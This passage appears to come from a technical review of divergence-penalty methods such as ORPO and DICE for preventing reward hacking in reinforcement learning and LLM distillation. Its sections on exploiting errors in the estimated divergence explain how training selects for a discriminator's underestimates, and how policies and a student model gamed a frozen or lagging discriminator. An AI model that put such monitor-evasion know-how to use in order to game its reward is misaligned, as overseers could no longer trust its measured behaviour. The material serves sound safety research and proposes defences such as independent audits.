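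For policy regularisation, the limit rarely matters while the policy is near the reference. The trained policy in the three-group example spends a fifth of its time in exploits, but its KL divergence is only 0.52. The penalty should stop the policy from drifting well before the divergence reaches 8 nats. The difficulty with rare states is more pressing because it appears at much smaller divergences.

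### Reusing old samples

Kostrikov and colleagues note that replacing TRPO with PPO can cut GAIL's interaction with the environment from 25 million steps to about 10 million. Their Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) goes further by training both the discriminator and the policy on samples from a replay buffer, which cut interaction by a factor of 10 on average. In a large comparison of imitation methods, Orsini and colleagues also found that PPO needed far more samples than the three algorithms that learn from stored data, and that in most environments it was best never to delete anything from the buffer.

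In principle, one can correct the bias from old samples by weighting each one by how often the current policy visits its state-action pair, divided by how often that pair appears in the buffer. But this weight is itself an occupancy ratio, and estimating it is as hard as the original problem. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that DAC worked well without the weights. That result may not carry over to policy regularisation, where samples collected before the policy found an exploit would make the exploit look rarer than it is.

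Reference samples do not have this problem because the reference policy never changes, so samples from the first iteration are as valid as those from the last. Reusing them also helps because most of the error in the χ² estimate comes from the reference samples. With ten stored reference batches, the three-group example would need about 2,600 samples per batch instead of 12,250 for a 10% error. ORPO could therefore keep the reference batches that Laidlaw and colleagues collect at every iteration. Because this pool keeps growing, the discriminator would be less likely to memorise it than a fixed log.

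### Estimating the ratio without running the policy

The DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods need no samples from the trained policy. They use a set of starting states and recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

An older approach reweights whole recorded trajectories by multiplying π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) over all their steps. The variance of this product can grow exponentially. If a policy takes some action 2% of the time at every step and the reference takes it 1% of the time, the variance reaches about 150 after 500 steps. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid the product by estimating the occupancy ratio directly. They also do not need to know which policy, or mixture of policies, produced the data. The derivation has four steps:

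1. **Write the ratio as the solution of a minimisation problem.** For any function x(s, a), consider ½ · E_ref[x²] − E_π[x]. At each pair this is ½ · μ_ref · x² − μ_π · x, which is smallest when x = μ_π / μ_ref. The second term, however, still needs samples from the trained policy.

2. **Replace x with a difference.** Let x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the trained policy would take there. The new function ν resembles a value function. It is the discounted sum of x along the trained policy's future path.

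3. **Cancel the later steps.** Averaged over the trained policy's trajectories, γ · ν from one step cancels against ν from the next. Only the starting step remains, so E_π[x] = (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]. Recorded starting states and the policy's own action probabilities are enough to calculate it.

4. **Remove the square.** The first term now contains the square of an average over next states, but the data usually contain only one next state for each pair, which would bias the gradient. A second function ζ solves this, because ½x² is the largest value of xζ − ½ζ² over all ζ.

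The final objective, minimised over ν and maximised over ζ, is

E_ref[(ν(s, a) − γ · ν(s′, a′)) · ζ(s, a) − ½ · ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

At the solution, ζ equals the occupancy ratio. The cancellation in step 3 expresses the same conservation of flow as the balance equation for occupancies, but it uses recorded transitions instead of known transition probabilities.

In the two-state example from the first section, the trained policy moves to the bad state with probability 2% per step and the reference policy with probability 1%. This example has an exact solution at γ = 0.99.

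| State and action | Occupancy ratio | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, stay | 0.66 | 110.9 |
| Good state, move | 1.34 | 133.6 |
| Bad state | 1.34 | 133.6 |

Both policies start in the good state, where ν averages 111.4 over the trained policy's actions. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1.114, which is one plus the χ² divergence. The method has therefore found, without running the trained policy, how much more time that policy would spend in the bad state.

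### What the DICE methods cost

The table also shows a weakness of DualDICE, which learns ζ from small differences between large numbers. The ratio for staying, for example, is 110.92 − 0.99 × 111.38, so a 1% error in the first number alone would change the ratio from 0.66 to 1.77 or −0.45. Nothing in the basic objective keeps ζ positive, and *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), which uses DualDICE as a baseline, reports some negative ratios. A classifier's ratio, e^d, is always positive, though it can still be badly wrong. DualDICE is also harder to train because it replaces the discriminator's ordinary minimisation with a min-max problem.

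Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, applied the same substitution to KL divergence. Their method, ValueDICE, trains the policy directly on

log E_E[e^(ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

where E_E is an average over the expert's data. Minimising over ν gives minus the KL divergence, and the policy then maximises the result. No separate reinforcement learning algorithm is necessary, because ν already plays the role of a value function. Unlike DAC, the objective measures the current policy's divergence from the expert and not the replay buffer's.

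The same algebra works with a task reward. Substituting x = R/λ + γ · E[ν(s′, a′)] − ν(s, a) turns the KL-penalised objective J(π, R) − λ · KL(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) into

min over ν of λ · { (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)] + log E_ref[e^(R/λ + γ · E[ν(s′, a′)] − ν(s, a))] }

A designer could in principle train a regularised policy from a fixed log this way, with no discriminator and no new simulation. But the exponential brings back the problem of rare states. When λ is small, the average can depend almost entirely on the few recorded pairs with the highest proxy reward, which may be exploits.

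ValueDICE takes the logarithm of an average, so gradients calculated from small batches are biased, and the average over next states inside the exponential adds further bias. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson found that the biased gradients were good enough on their benchmarks. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) criticise ValueDICE for mixing in replay samples when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the problem it is solving, and for a derivation that relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. Their alternative, SoftDICE, recovered the expert's policy from a single demonstration without further data.

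*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) traces the trouble to the derivation's requirement that samples follow the occupancy measure exactly, which ordinary recordings may not do. In the paper's HalfCheetah experiments, ValueDICE's results depended on which of several reinforcement learning algorithms had produced the demonstrations, and some runs failed to learn the expert's policy.

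DICE methods would reduce sampling only modestly for a method like ORPO, since PPO collects policy samples anyway. They are more useful when running an untested policy is dangerous, as with insulin doses for real patients. But they cannot make up for gaps in the reference data. Nachum and colleagues assume that the data cover every pair the trained policy visits and that the ratio is bounded. If a hospital's records contain no patient whose glucose fell to a certain level, neither a DICE estimator nor a classifier can learn from those records what a policy would do to patients at that level.

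## How a policy can exploit errors in the estimated divergence

A discriminator's errors matter more when a policy trains against its estimates than when a researcher uses it to measure the divergence of a finished policy. Training maximises the proxy reward minus an estimated penalty, so it favours behaviour whose proxy reward is high and behaviour whose penalty the discriminator underestimates. An error that is harmless on average can become harmful because the policy moves towards the behaviour where the error occurs.

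### Why training selects for underestimates

Write G(π) for the objective with the exact divergence, J(π, R_proxy) − λ√χ², and b(π) for the error in the estimate, √χ̂² − √χ². Training then maximises G(π) − λ · b(π). Let π* be the policy that maximises G, and π̂ the policy that maximises the estimated objective. On the estimated objective, π̂ scores at least as well as π*, so

G(π̂) − λ · b(π̂) ≥ G(π*) − λ · b(π*)

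By definition, G(π*) is at least as large as G(π̂), so b(π̂) cannot exceed b(π*). The error in the divergence estimate is therefore either the same for the policy that training selects as for the policy that an exact penalty would select, or shifted towards underestimation. Rearranging also shows that the loss in G from using the estimate, G(π*) − G(π̂), is at most λ · [b(π*) − b(π̂)]. An error that is the same for every policy cancels, so it causes no loss.

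Selection can turn small random errors into a large one. Suppose an environment has 100 rare behaviours with the same high proxy reward, each with a true occupancy ratio of 20. Suppose also that the discriminator's logits for them have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors nearly cancel on average, but the lowest is typically about −2.5. The behaviour with that error has an estimated ratio of about 1.6 instead of 20, so training will favour it. Theoretical bounds on the discriminator's average error do not rule this out.

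PPO raises the probability of actions that lead to above-average reward, and a penalty that is too low raises the reward just as a real improvement would. The policy can therefore exploit errors in the estimated divergence without modelling the discriminator or aiming to deceive it.

The argument treats the estimate as a fixed function of the policy, but ORPO keeps retraining its discriminator. An error that changes at random between iterations moves the policy only a little before it disappears. Errors that recur at every iteration are more dangerous because PPO's small updates can add up.

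### An exploit with an understated logit

In the three-group example, the correct logit for exploits is 3.0. The next table shows the effect of a lower output for exploits when the discriminator's other two logits are correct. The rewards in the table combine the proxy rewards from earlier sections (1 for ordinary pairs and 2 for exploits) with the e^d version of the penalty, at the recommended weight of λ = 0.28.

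| Logit for exploits | Estimated ratio | √χ̂² | Penalty per exploit visit, before multiplying by λ | Training reward, exploits | Training reward, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (correct) | 20 | 1.96 | 10.2 | −0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.86 | 5.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.62 | 4.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With a logit of 1.5, the estimated ratio falls by a factor of 4.5, but the penalty only halves. The penalty is the ratio divided by √χ̂², and exploits account for most of χ̂², so understating their ratio also lowers the denominator. If √χ̂² had stayed at 1.96, the penalty would have fallen to 2.3. When exploits account for most of the divergence, the penalty scales roughly with the square root of the estimated ratio.

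This softening keeps exploits unattractive at a logit of 1.5, but not at 1.0. Exploits become attractive when the estimated ratio drops below about 3.1. Subtracting 1 from e^d would not change that threshold, because it shifts the rewards of all groups equally. The softening is also weaker for an exploit that contributes little to χ̂², such as one the policy has just begun to visit. KL penalties have no such rescaling, so a logit of 1.5 instead of 3.0 halves the penalty.

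### A discriminator that lags behind the policy

A discriminator that has had too few updates gives new behaviour a logit close to the one it had before the policy changed. If the policy used to avoid an exploit, that logit is low, so the first visits to the exploit receive little penalty. Liu and colleagues found evidence of this in ORPO, whose policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy rarely or never visits, even though an accurate ratio there would be very large. They attributed this to the original code, which gives the discriminator only a few gradient updates per iteration.

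In the traffic simulation, the original discriminator's loss stayed at around 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that outputs a logit of zero everywhere has about the same loss, so the original had learned almost nothing. A flat loss alone is weak evidence of poor training, because it can also mean that the two policies hardly differ. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a variant, ORPO*, which keeps ORPO's objective and network sizes but trains the discriminator for longer.

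| Setting | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data per iteration | 200 | 15 | 20 |
| Discriminator learning rate | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Samples per gradient update | 16,384 | 64 | 1,024 |

With this schedule, the traffic discriminator's loss fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within an iteration. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, longer training hardly lowered the loss, so training was stopped early to save time. Even so, total training time in the pandemic simulation rose from 14 hours to 19.

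A loss of 0.2 means the discriminator gives the correct class a probability of about 0.9 for a typical sample. But this is a training loss, and the discriminator can easily memorise samples over 200 passes through the same batch. Traffic policies start as copies of the reference, so a drop this large in the first iterations could only come from memorisation. Some of the extra training may therefore have replaced underfitting with overfitting.

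The next table compares the resulting policies. "Unseen" pairs are those that the reference policy never visited, as far as Liu and colleagues could detect. In the tomato gridworld, they identified these pairs by counting visits in 1,000 trajectories. In the other environments, they treated a pair as unseen if the discriminator's output became infinite. Glucose rewards are in thousands, and traffic rewards are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

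| Environment | Time in unseen pairs, ORPO | Time in unseen pairs, ORPO* | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, ORPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.038% | 0.018% | −1,004 | −666 | −799 |
| Tomato | 0.025% | 0.003% | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 |
| Pandemic | None found | None found | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 |
| Glucose | None found | None found | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 |

Better discriminator training halved the time the policy spent in unseen pairs in the traffic simulation and cut it by almost nine tenths in the tomato gridworld. But true reward fell in both environments and rose in the other two. Liu and colleagues also calculated the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation with the proxy, excluding unseen pairs. ORPO* did better than ORPO on this measure in all four environments, most clearly in the glucose simulation, where the worst-case reward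 rose from −27.5 to −8.8 standard deviations.

Clipping cannot easily explain the traffic visits, and an undertrained discriminator is a better explanation. ORPO's limit on the penalty there is 10 per step, and the standard deviation of the proxy reward is only 0.0002. If the discriminator had detected the unseen pairs and ORPO had applied the full penalty, spending 0.038% of the time in them would have lowered the average reward by 0.0038, or 19 standard deviations. Training would then have pushed the policy strongly away from those pairs.

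The size of the improvement is less certain. Liu and colleagues also ran the original ORPO with a range of penalty weights. In the traffic simulation, the policy spent 0.55% of its time in unseen pairs with a weight of 0.000199 and 0.087% with a weight of 0.000195. A 2% change in the weight should not cause a sixfold difference. In the tomato gridworld, the share was 0.15% with a weight of 0.046 and 2.8% with a weight of 0.043. Results evidently vary substantially for reasons other than discriminator training, so the reductions in the table could partly be due to chance.

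### Exploitation that the discriminator missed

Liu and colleagues suggest that in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator may still have been undertrained, or may be unable to detect rare events outside the reference policy's support. They do not conclude that the policies stayed within the reference's data, and they leave more reliable detection as an open problem.

Liu and colleagues' pandemic rewards suggest that the discriminator missed a difference between ORPO's policy and the reference policy. The true reward equals the proxy reward plus a term for political cost. The reference policy scores −12.01 on both, so it incurs practically no political cost. ORPO's policy scores −10.61 on the proxy and −12.84 on the true reward, a political cost of 2.23. It must have reached states or taken actions that carry a political cost, which the reference policy rarely or never does,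 yet the discriminator's outputs remained small. ORPO's policy also earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the reference policy, so it was hacking its reward. ORPO* scores −11.06 on both rewards, and Liu and colleagues confirm that its political cost is exactly zero.

This is the most direct sign in their results that an inaccurate penalty let a policy exploit a flaw in the proxy, and that more discriminator updates stopped it. It comes from one environment and one penalty weight. At the other weights they tried, ORPO's true reward ranged from −12.49 to −11.45, so the original version did not always do worse than the reference.

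More discriminator updates are thus a sensible remedy only for lag. They cannot supply missing reference data or inputs, and they increase the risk of memorisation. A practitioner could stop updating the discriminator when its loss on held-out trajectories stops falling, instead of fixing the number of passes in advance. The extra updates would then happen in iterations where the policy has changed and there is something new to learn.

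### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

The most extreme form of lag is a discriminator that never updates. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept training. They trained a small language model, the student, to write like a larger one, the teacher, using the teacher's text but not its probabilities. Their discriminator scores both models' responses to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student's reward is the score its response receives. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

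For the frozen version, they first trained the student for one pass on the teacher's responses. They then trained the discriminator for two passes on that student's output and used it, frozen, as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no reward hacking through thousands of steps.

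When a student starts writing 1,300-token responses, they are unlike anything in the frozen discriminator's training data, so their scores are extrapolations. A co-trained discriminator receives those responses in its next batch, labelled as the student's, and lowers their score. The exploit therefore raises the score less once the student uses it often.

However, the comparison overstates the effect of estimation error. A frozen discriminator would cause trouble even if it had been perfect when its training stopped. Its score would still approximate the log ratio between the teacher and the student at that moment, and the student would maximise this fixed reward by producing the highest-scoring text every time. The experiment therefore supports continuing to train the discriminator, but it does not separate the effect of the discriminator's errors from the effect of keeping the reward fixed.

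Co-training may not have entirely removed the drift towards long answers. The table shows average response lengths in tokens on the main test set, where the teacher averaged 329.

| Student size | Before training | Trained on the teacher's text only | With a co-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |

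All three students started close to the teacher's response length but ended up writing responses 26% to 33% longer than the teacher's. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by requiring an acceptable response length, so their published averages would leave out any version that had drifted further. The contrast with 1,300 tokens is still large, but the results do not rule out a milder form of the same exploit.

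In a second test, removing the discriminator's initial training pass while keeping the student's lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the main test set from 50.8 to 49.0. A student trained on the teacher's text alone scored 49.2. The discriminator had started too far behind to give the student anything useful to learn from, but Chi and colleagues do not report that the student exploited the discriminator.

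### Forgotten exploits and stored samples

A co-trained discriminator that sees only current behaviour can forget what it learned about earlier behaviour. Suppose the policy in the three-group example used to spend 20% of its time in exploits and has since abandoned them. The reference samples still contain 1% exploits and the policy's samples contain none, so the estimated ratio falls towards zero. That estimate is correct for the current policy, but the next few visits to an exploit would incur almost no penalty until the discriminator was updated.

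If the exploit is absent from both the policy's samples and the reference data, no sample constrains its logit. Updates for other behaviour can then move that logit up or down, because all the outputs share the same weights. ORPO reduces this danger by training the discriminator on each new batch before calculating the penalty, so if the policy returns to the exploit, those visits count in the same iteration. A handful of visits may still have little influence if the discriminator gets only a few updates.

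In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on the method of Chi and colleagues. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between student and teacher responses, and drew half of each discriminator batch from this pool and half from the current student. The student still learned only from new responses. The batch size and number of updates stayed the same, so the discriminator got no extra training.

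In one run of 748 updates, they measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above a new one from the student.

| Discriminator accuracy on new responses | Current samples only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over training | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest value | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Number of times below 50% | 6 | 1 |

An accuracy below 50% means that the student's newest responses scored higher than the teacher's more often than not. The reward then favours whatever the student has just started doing. A student that had found a weakness in the discriminator would be expected to cause such dips, but sampling noise or a genuine improvement could also cause them. Ma and colleagues caution that the accuracy depends on both the student and the discriminator, since each method's student produced its own test responses.

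Response quality also improved. The pool gave a higher score in all 24 combinations of two students, three language models as judges and four sets of prompts. The average gain was 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. The combinations share prompts and students, so they count as far fewer than 24 independent tests. Better scores also do not show that old exploits would otherwise have returned, so that part of the explanation remains an inference.

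The drawback of using stored samples for an occupancy penalty is that they change the quantity being estimated. In the example of the abandoned exploit, an equal mixture of current and old samples would give an estimated ratio of 10. This would discourage the policy from returning to the exploit, but it would overstate the current divergence. For a newly discovered exploit, the mixture would understate the divergence, as with the replay buffers discussed earlier. The pool used by Ma and colleagues covered only 16 training steps, so it would not preserve an exploit from hundreds of steps earlier. They prove that a pool reduces the error in the learned reward if it lowers the variance by more than it adds in squared bias, but they measure neither.

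A designer could avoid the trade-off by storing samples of known exploits and using them only to test the discriminator. If the discriminator's logit for a stored exploit fell sharply, policy training could pause while the discriminator relearned to detect it.

### Clipping and trimming

Clipping limits how much the penalty can reduce the training reward at any single step, however large the estimated ratio is. In the three-group example, with a correct discriminator and λ = 0.28, the e^d − 1 penalty reduces an exploit's training reward by 2.71. If clipping limited this reduction to 0.5, an exploit would earn a training reward of 1.5, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary pair. Any limit below about 0.95 would make exploits the best choice. Theorem 5.1 excludes policies that visit pairs outside the reference policy's support, but with clipping, each such visit reduces the training reward by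 no more than the limit.

This route is an inference from the formula. In the clipping tests that Laidlaw and colleagues ran, a limit ten times smaller hardly changed the results. But a designer who cannot measure the true reward would not see the problem if it arose. The designer does know the proxy reward, and can at least set the limit above the largest possible difference in proxy reward between two steps, which is 2 in the example. The full penalty then outweighs any immediate gain, though not necessarily a gain that arrives many steps later.

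ORPO's trimmed mean can drop behaviour that takes up less than 1% of the policy's time from χ̂², but the penalty still applies to each visit. Suppose a policy spends 79.5% of its time in ordinary pairs, 20% in unusual pairs and 0.5% in exploits, while the reference spends 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%. The exploits then have an occupancy ratio of 50.

| Quantity | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
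| χ̂² | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Penalty per exploit visit, before multiplying by λ | 82 | 151 |

Trimming removes more than two thirds of the estimated divergence, yet it almost doubles the penalty for each exploit visit. A policy therefore gains nothing from keeping its exploits below the 1% threshold, provided the discriminator detects them. However, someone who monitors training through χ̂² would see a misleadingly small number. Reporting the untrimmed value or the largest ratios in each batch alongside it would avoid this.

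### Inputs that omit the relevant variable

If the discriminator's input lacks the variable that distinguishes exploits from ordinary behaviour, more training cannot correct the estimate. If the discriminator cannot tell exploits from ordinary pairs in the three-group example, as in an earlier section, the λ and penalty formula from the clipping example would give exploits a bonus of 0.09 instead of a penalty of 2.71. A policy that changed only the missing variable could then raise its proxy reward without incurring a penalty.

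Exploitation may have occurred in the traffic simulation. Both reward functions there include acceleration, which is the action the policy chooses. A discriminator given only states therefore lacks information that the rewards depend on, and Theorem 5.1 no longer applies to its estimate. This could explain why the state-only χ² penalty did much worse there than the state-action penalty. However, the best policies trained with the state-only penalty still slightly outperformed the reference, so the result does not demonstrate exploitation.

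### Limited capacity and ensembles

Even with the right inputs and unlimited data, a network of fixed size can represent only some functions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora and colleagues (2017) showed that adversarial training can appear successful while the learned distribution is far from its target. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarises their central result on capacity, which is that a discriminator with p weights cannot distinguish a distribution from one concentrated on about p/ε² points, where ε is the smallest difference in the training objective that counts as a detection.

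The proof uses m points drawn at random from the original distribution. For one fixed discriminator, the probability that the average output over these points differs from the average over the whole distribution by more than ε shrinks exponentially with m · ε². A network with p weights has roughly (1/ε)^p noticeably different settings. Once m is somewhat larger than p/ε², the two averages almost certainly agree to within about ε for all these settings at once, so no choice of weights lets the discriminator distinguish the m points from the full distribution.

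With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 million points for ORPO's 66,000-weight discriminator. In a continuous state space, an occupancy measure confined to 7 million state-action pairs would have an infinite χ² divergence from a reference that spreads over the whole space, yet the discriminator would not detect the difference. The theorem proves that such a failure can exist, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The points in the proof are random draws from the reference, so they would be no more harmful than the reference's own behaviour. To exploit the error, a policy would need a high proxy reward as well as a low penalty.

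Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that even single-neuron networks are enough, in principle, to give any two different distributions a distance above zero. This is compatible with the earlier result because a distance above zero can still be too small to notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a small distance may mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminator is too weak to distinguish them.

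Rare exploits are particularly easy for the discriminator to miss. In the trimming example, learning to distinguish the exploits from ordinary pairs would lower the loss by only 0.003, out of about 1.4, so a discriminator with limited capacity or training time will learn more common differences first.

Using a larger discriminator, an obvious remedy, lowered scores in experiments by Chi and colleagues. A 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, and a 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 50.5 when its discriminator was doubled in size. They attribute this to an imbalance between the student and the discriminator. Their aim was imitation, so the result does not show whether a larger discriminator would estimate ratios more accurately.

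An ensemble trains several discriminators from different starting weights and combines their outputs. For the example with 100 rare behaviours, the table shows the typical lowest error among the 100 combined logits, assuming five discriminators with independent errors.

| Logit used for the penalty | Lowest error | Estimated ratio for a true ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One discriminator | −2.5 | 1.6 |
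| Average of five | −1.1 | 6.5 |
| Highest of five | −0.3 | 14 |

Using the highest logit leaves the policy almost no opportunity to exploit errors. However, the highest of five errors averages about +1.2, so the ensemble would overstate a typical ratio by a factor of about 3 and discourage harmless departures from the reference. Ensembles also help only to the extent that their members make different errors, and five networks with the same inputs, size and gaps in their reference data will have many errors in common.

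Liu and colleagues tested a related idea, an ensemble of reward models. They trained a language model on the average of five small reward models. It achieved a true reward of 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy and 16.51 for a single reward model with a χ² penalty. They conclude that ensembles alone do not adequately prevent reward hacking. The five models had the same architecture and training data, so their errors were probably far from independent. They report no comparable result for ensembles of discriminators.

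### A separate discriminator for auditing

A designer can also train a second discriminator whose output never affects the policy's reward, so policy training cannot select for its errors. At regular intervals, the designer would collect new trajectories from both policies, train this discriminator from scratch until its held-out loss stops falling, and compare its divergence estimate with the one used for the penalty. In the example with an exploit logit of 1.5, the discriminator used for the penalty would estimate χ² as 0.74, while an accurate audit would give 3.84. A gap like that would be a reason to stop training and inspect the pairs on which the two discriminators disagree most.

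The audit does not have to run at every iteration, so it can use far more data and training than the discriminator that supplies the penalty. It can also use inputs that the training discriminator lacks, such as the simulator's full internal state. If it uses the same inputs and architecture, it may fail to detect the same exploits. In the pandemic results, for example, the discriminator's outputs stayed small even for a policy that incurred a political cost when the reference policy incurred none. A comparison of logged quantities, such as the average of each variable under the two policies, would have revealed that difference without a classifier.

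An audit loses some of its independence when designers use it to choose between policies. If a designer trains ten policies and keeps the one with the lowest audited divergence, the choice favours policies whose divergence the audit underestimates. Selection among ten candidates is much weaker than selection over hundreds of policy updates, but repeated tuning against the same audit would strengthen it. Training a new audit discriminator on new samples for the final check removes the part of this bias that comes from random error.

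## Whether an accurate divergence penalty would prevent reward hacking

Suppose the discriminator made no errors, so that training used the exact χ² divergence. Suppose the designer also knew r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and set λ as Theorem 5.1 recommends. Then the policy that maximises the objective could not be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy's true return. For the reference policy itself, this bound is zero, because it has no divergence from itself and no gain in proxy reward. The maximising policy's bound is at least as high, so its true return is at least the reference policy's.

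This rules out a net loss, but the policy can still visit exploits. Suppose a policy in the three-group example could have any occupancies. With an exact penalty at the recommended weight of 0.28, the best policy would spend 97.7% of its time in ordinary pairs, none in unusual pairs and 2.3% in exploits, more than twice the reference policy's 1%. Its true return would still rise from 0.88 to 0.93, because it would no longer visit the unusual pairs, which have zero true reward. If a single exploit would be disastrous, the designer needs a separate constraint.

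### Improvements that the bound cannot certify

The χ² divergence is infinite if a policy takes any action that the reference policy never takes, so an exact penalty blocks beneficial new actions as well as harmful ones. Adding some randomness to the reference makes the divergence finite, but often still very large. If a better strategy needs ten particular actions in a row and the reference takes each with probability 1%, the reference completes the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰.

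Inside the support, the bound depends on how closely the change in behaviour follows the proxy. Let k be the correlation between a policy's occupancy ratio and the proxy reward over the reference policy's data. The standard deviation of the ratio there is √χ², so the standardised gain in proxy reward equals k · √χ². The bound is therefore above zero only if

k > √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.9, k must exceed 0.44. For r = 0.4, it must exceed 0.92, so the policy would have to change its visits almost exactly in proportion to the proxy reward.

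Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.3 that useful policies can fail this condition. For every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards within the support, but no policy has a bound above zero. Their construction is simplest at r = 0.5. Episodes last one step, and the reference policy visits three state-action pairs equally often. A and B are alternative actions in one state, and C is the only action in another state. The last column is an addition to their example.

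| Pair | Proxy reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing A over B raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.33 and the true return from 0 to 0.67. But k is 0.5, below the 0.87 that the bound requires. Smaller shifts towards A have the same k, so the best policy under the exact penalty is the reference policy.

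The last column shows why this caution is reasonable. The reward function there also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, but always choosing A lowers the true return under it to −0.33. Choosing B more often would raise the true return under this function but lower it under the original, so no method that uses only the proxy and r can guarantee an improvement here.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a favourable result. For every r, there is an environment where the bound can exceed zero and maximising it gives the best possible policy under the true reward. Even then, a weaker proxy needs a larger divergence to guarantee the same improvement. Their Lemma A.2 implies that guaranteeing an improvement of one standard deviation in true reward requires a χ² of at least 2.5 when r is 0.9, and at least 23 when r is 0.4.

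### A test with measured occupancies

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski examined a related question in an appendix to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They asked whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy above a hacking one. They used four gridworlds and trained three policies for each of ten random seeds:

- The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the environment, without the exploit. It then stopped learning and served as the reference.
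- The hacking policy trained on the proxy reward in the full version.
- The oracle policy trained on the true reward in the full version.

They ran each policy 1,000 times and estimated its occupancies from the runs, without a discriminator. A seed passed if some λ above zero gave the oracle a higher penalised score than both other policies.

Write J_F, J_H and J_O for the proxy returns of the frozen, hacking and oracle policies, and D_H and D_O for the divergences of the last two from the frozen policy. The oracle beats the frozen policy if

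J_O − λ · D_O > J_F, so λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O

It beats the hacking policy if

J_O − λ · D_O > J_H − λ · D_H, so λ · (D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O

What this requires depends on which policy diverges more:

- If D_H > D_O, then λ > (J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O).
- If D_H < D_O, then λ < (J_O − J_H) / (D_O − D_H), which is possible only if J_O > J_H.
- If D_H = D_O, the oracle needs J_O > J_H, and λ makes no difference.

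The appendix prints the first case with its inequality reversed and omits the second. This is probably only a printing error. If the inequality had been applied as printed, a seed whose hacking policy had both the highest proxy return and the largest divergence would have passed whenever the oracle earned more than the frozen policy, which is hard to reconcile with the many results of 0%.

When the hacking policy earns the most and diverges the most, λ must be large enough that the oracle scores higher than the hacking policy, but small enough that it also scores higher than the frozen policy. Suppose the frozen policy earns 10 and the oracle earns 12 at a divergence of 1. If the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 6, any λ between 1.6 and 2 works. If it earns 20 at a divergence of 2, no λ works, because λ would have to be both above 8 and below 2. A penalty therefore cannot make the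 oracle score highest when a very profitable exploit diverges little from the reference.

The exploits in the four gridworlds were a button with a false reward (Box Moving), a shortcut with no penalty when the supervisor is away (Absent Supervisor), a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato (Tomato Watering), and a switch that makes rocks look valuable (Rocks and Diamonds). The table gives the share of seeds that passed. Softmax policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values, while ε-greedy policies choose the action with the highest estimated value except for a 5% chance of a random one.

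| Policy type | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Discriminator error cannot explain these failures. But the percentages depend heavily on how the researchers added randomness to the policies, a choice that moved the results for Box Moving and Absent Supervisor in opposite directions. The researchers also do not explain how they treated pairs that the frozen policy never visited in its 1,000 runs. If they used raw counts, the divergence would be infinite whenever the oracle visited such a pair, and the seed would fail.

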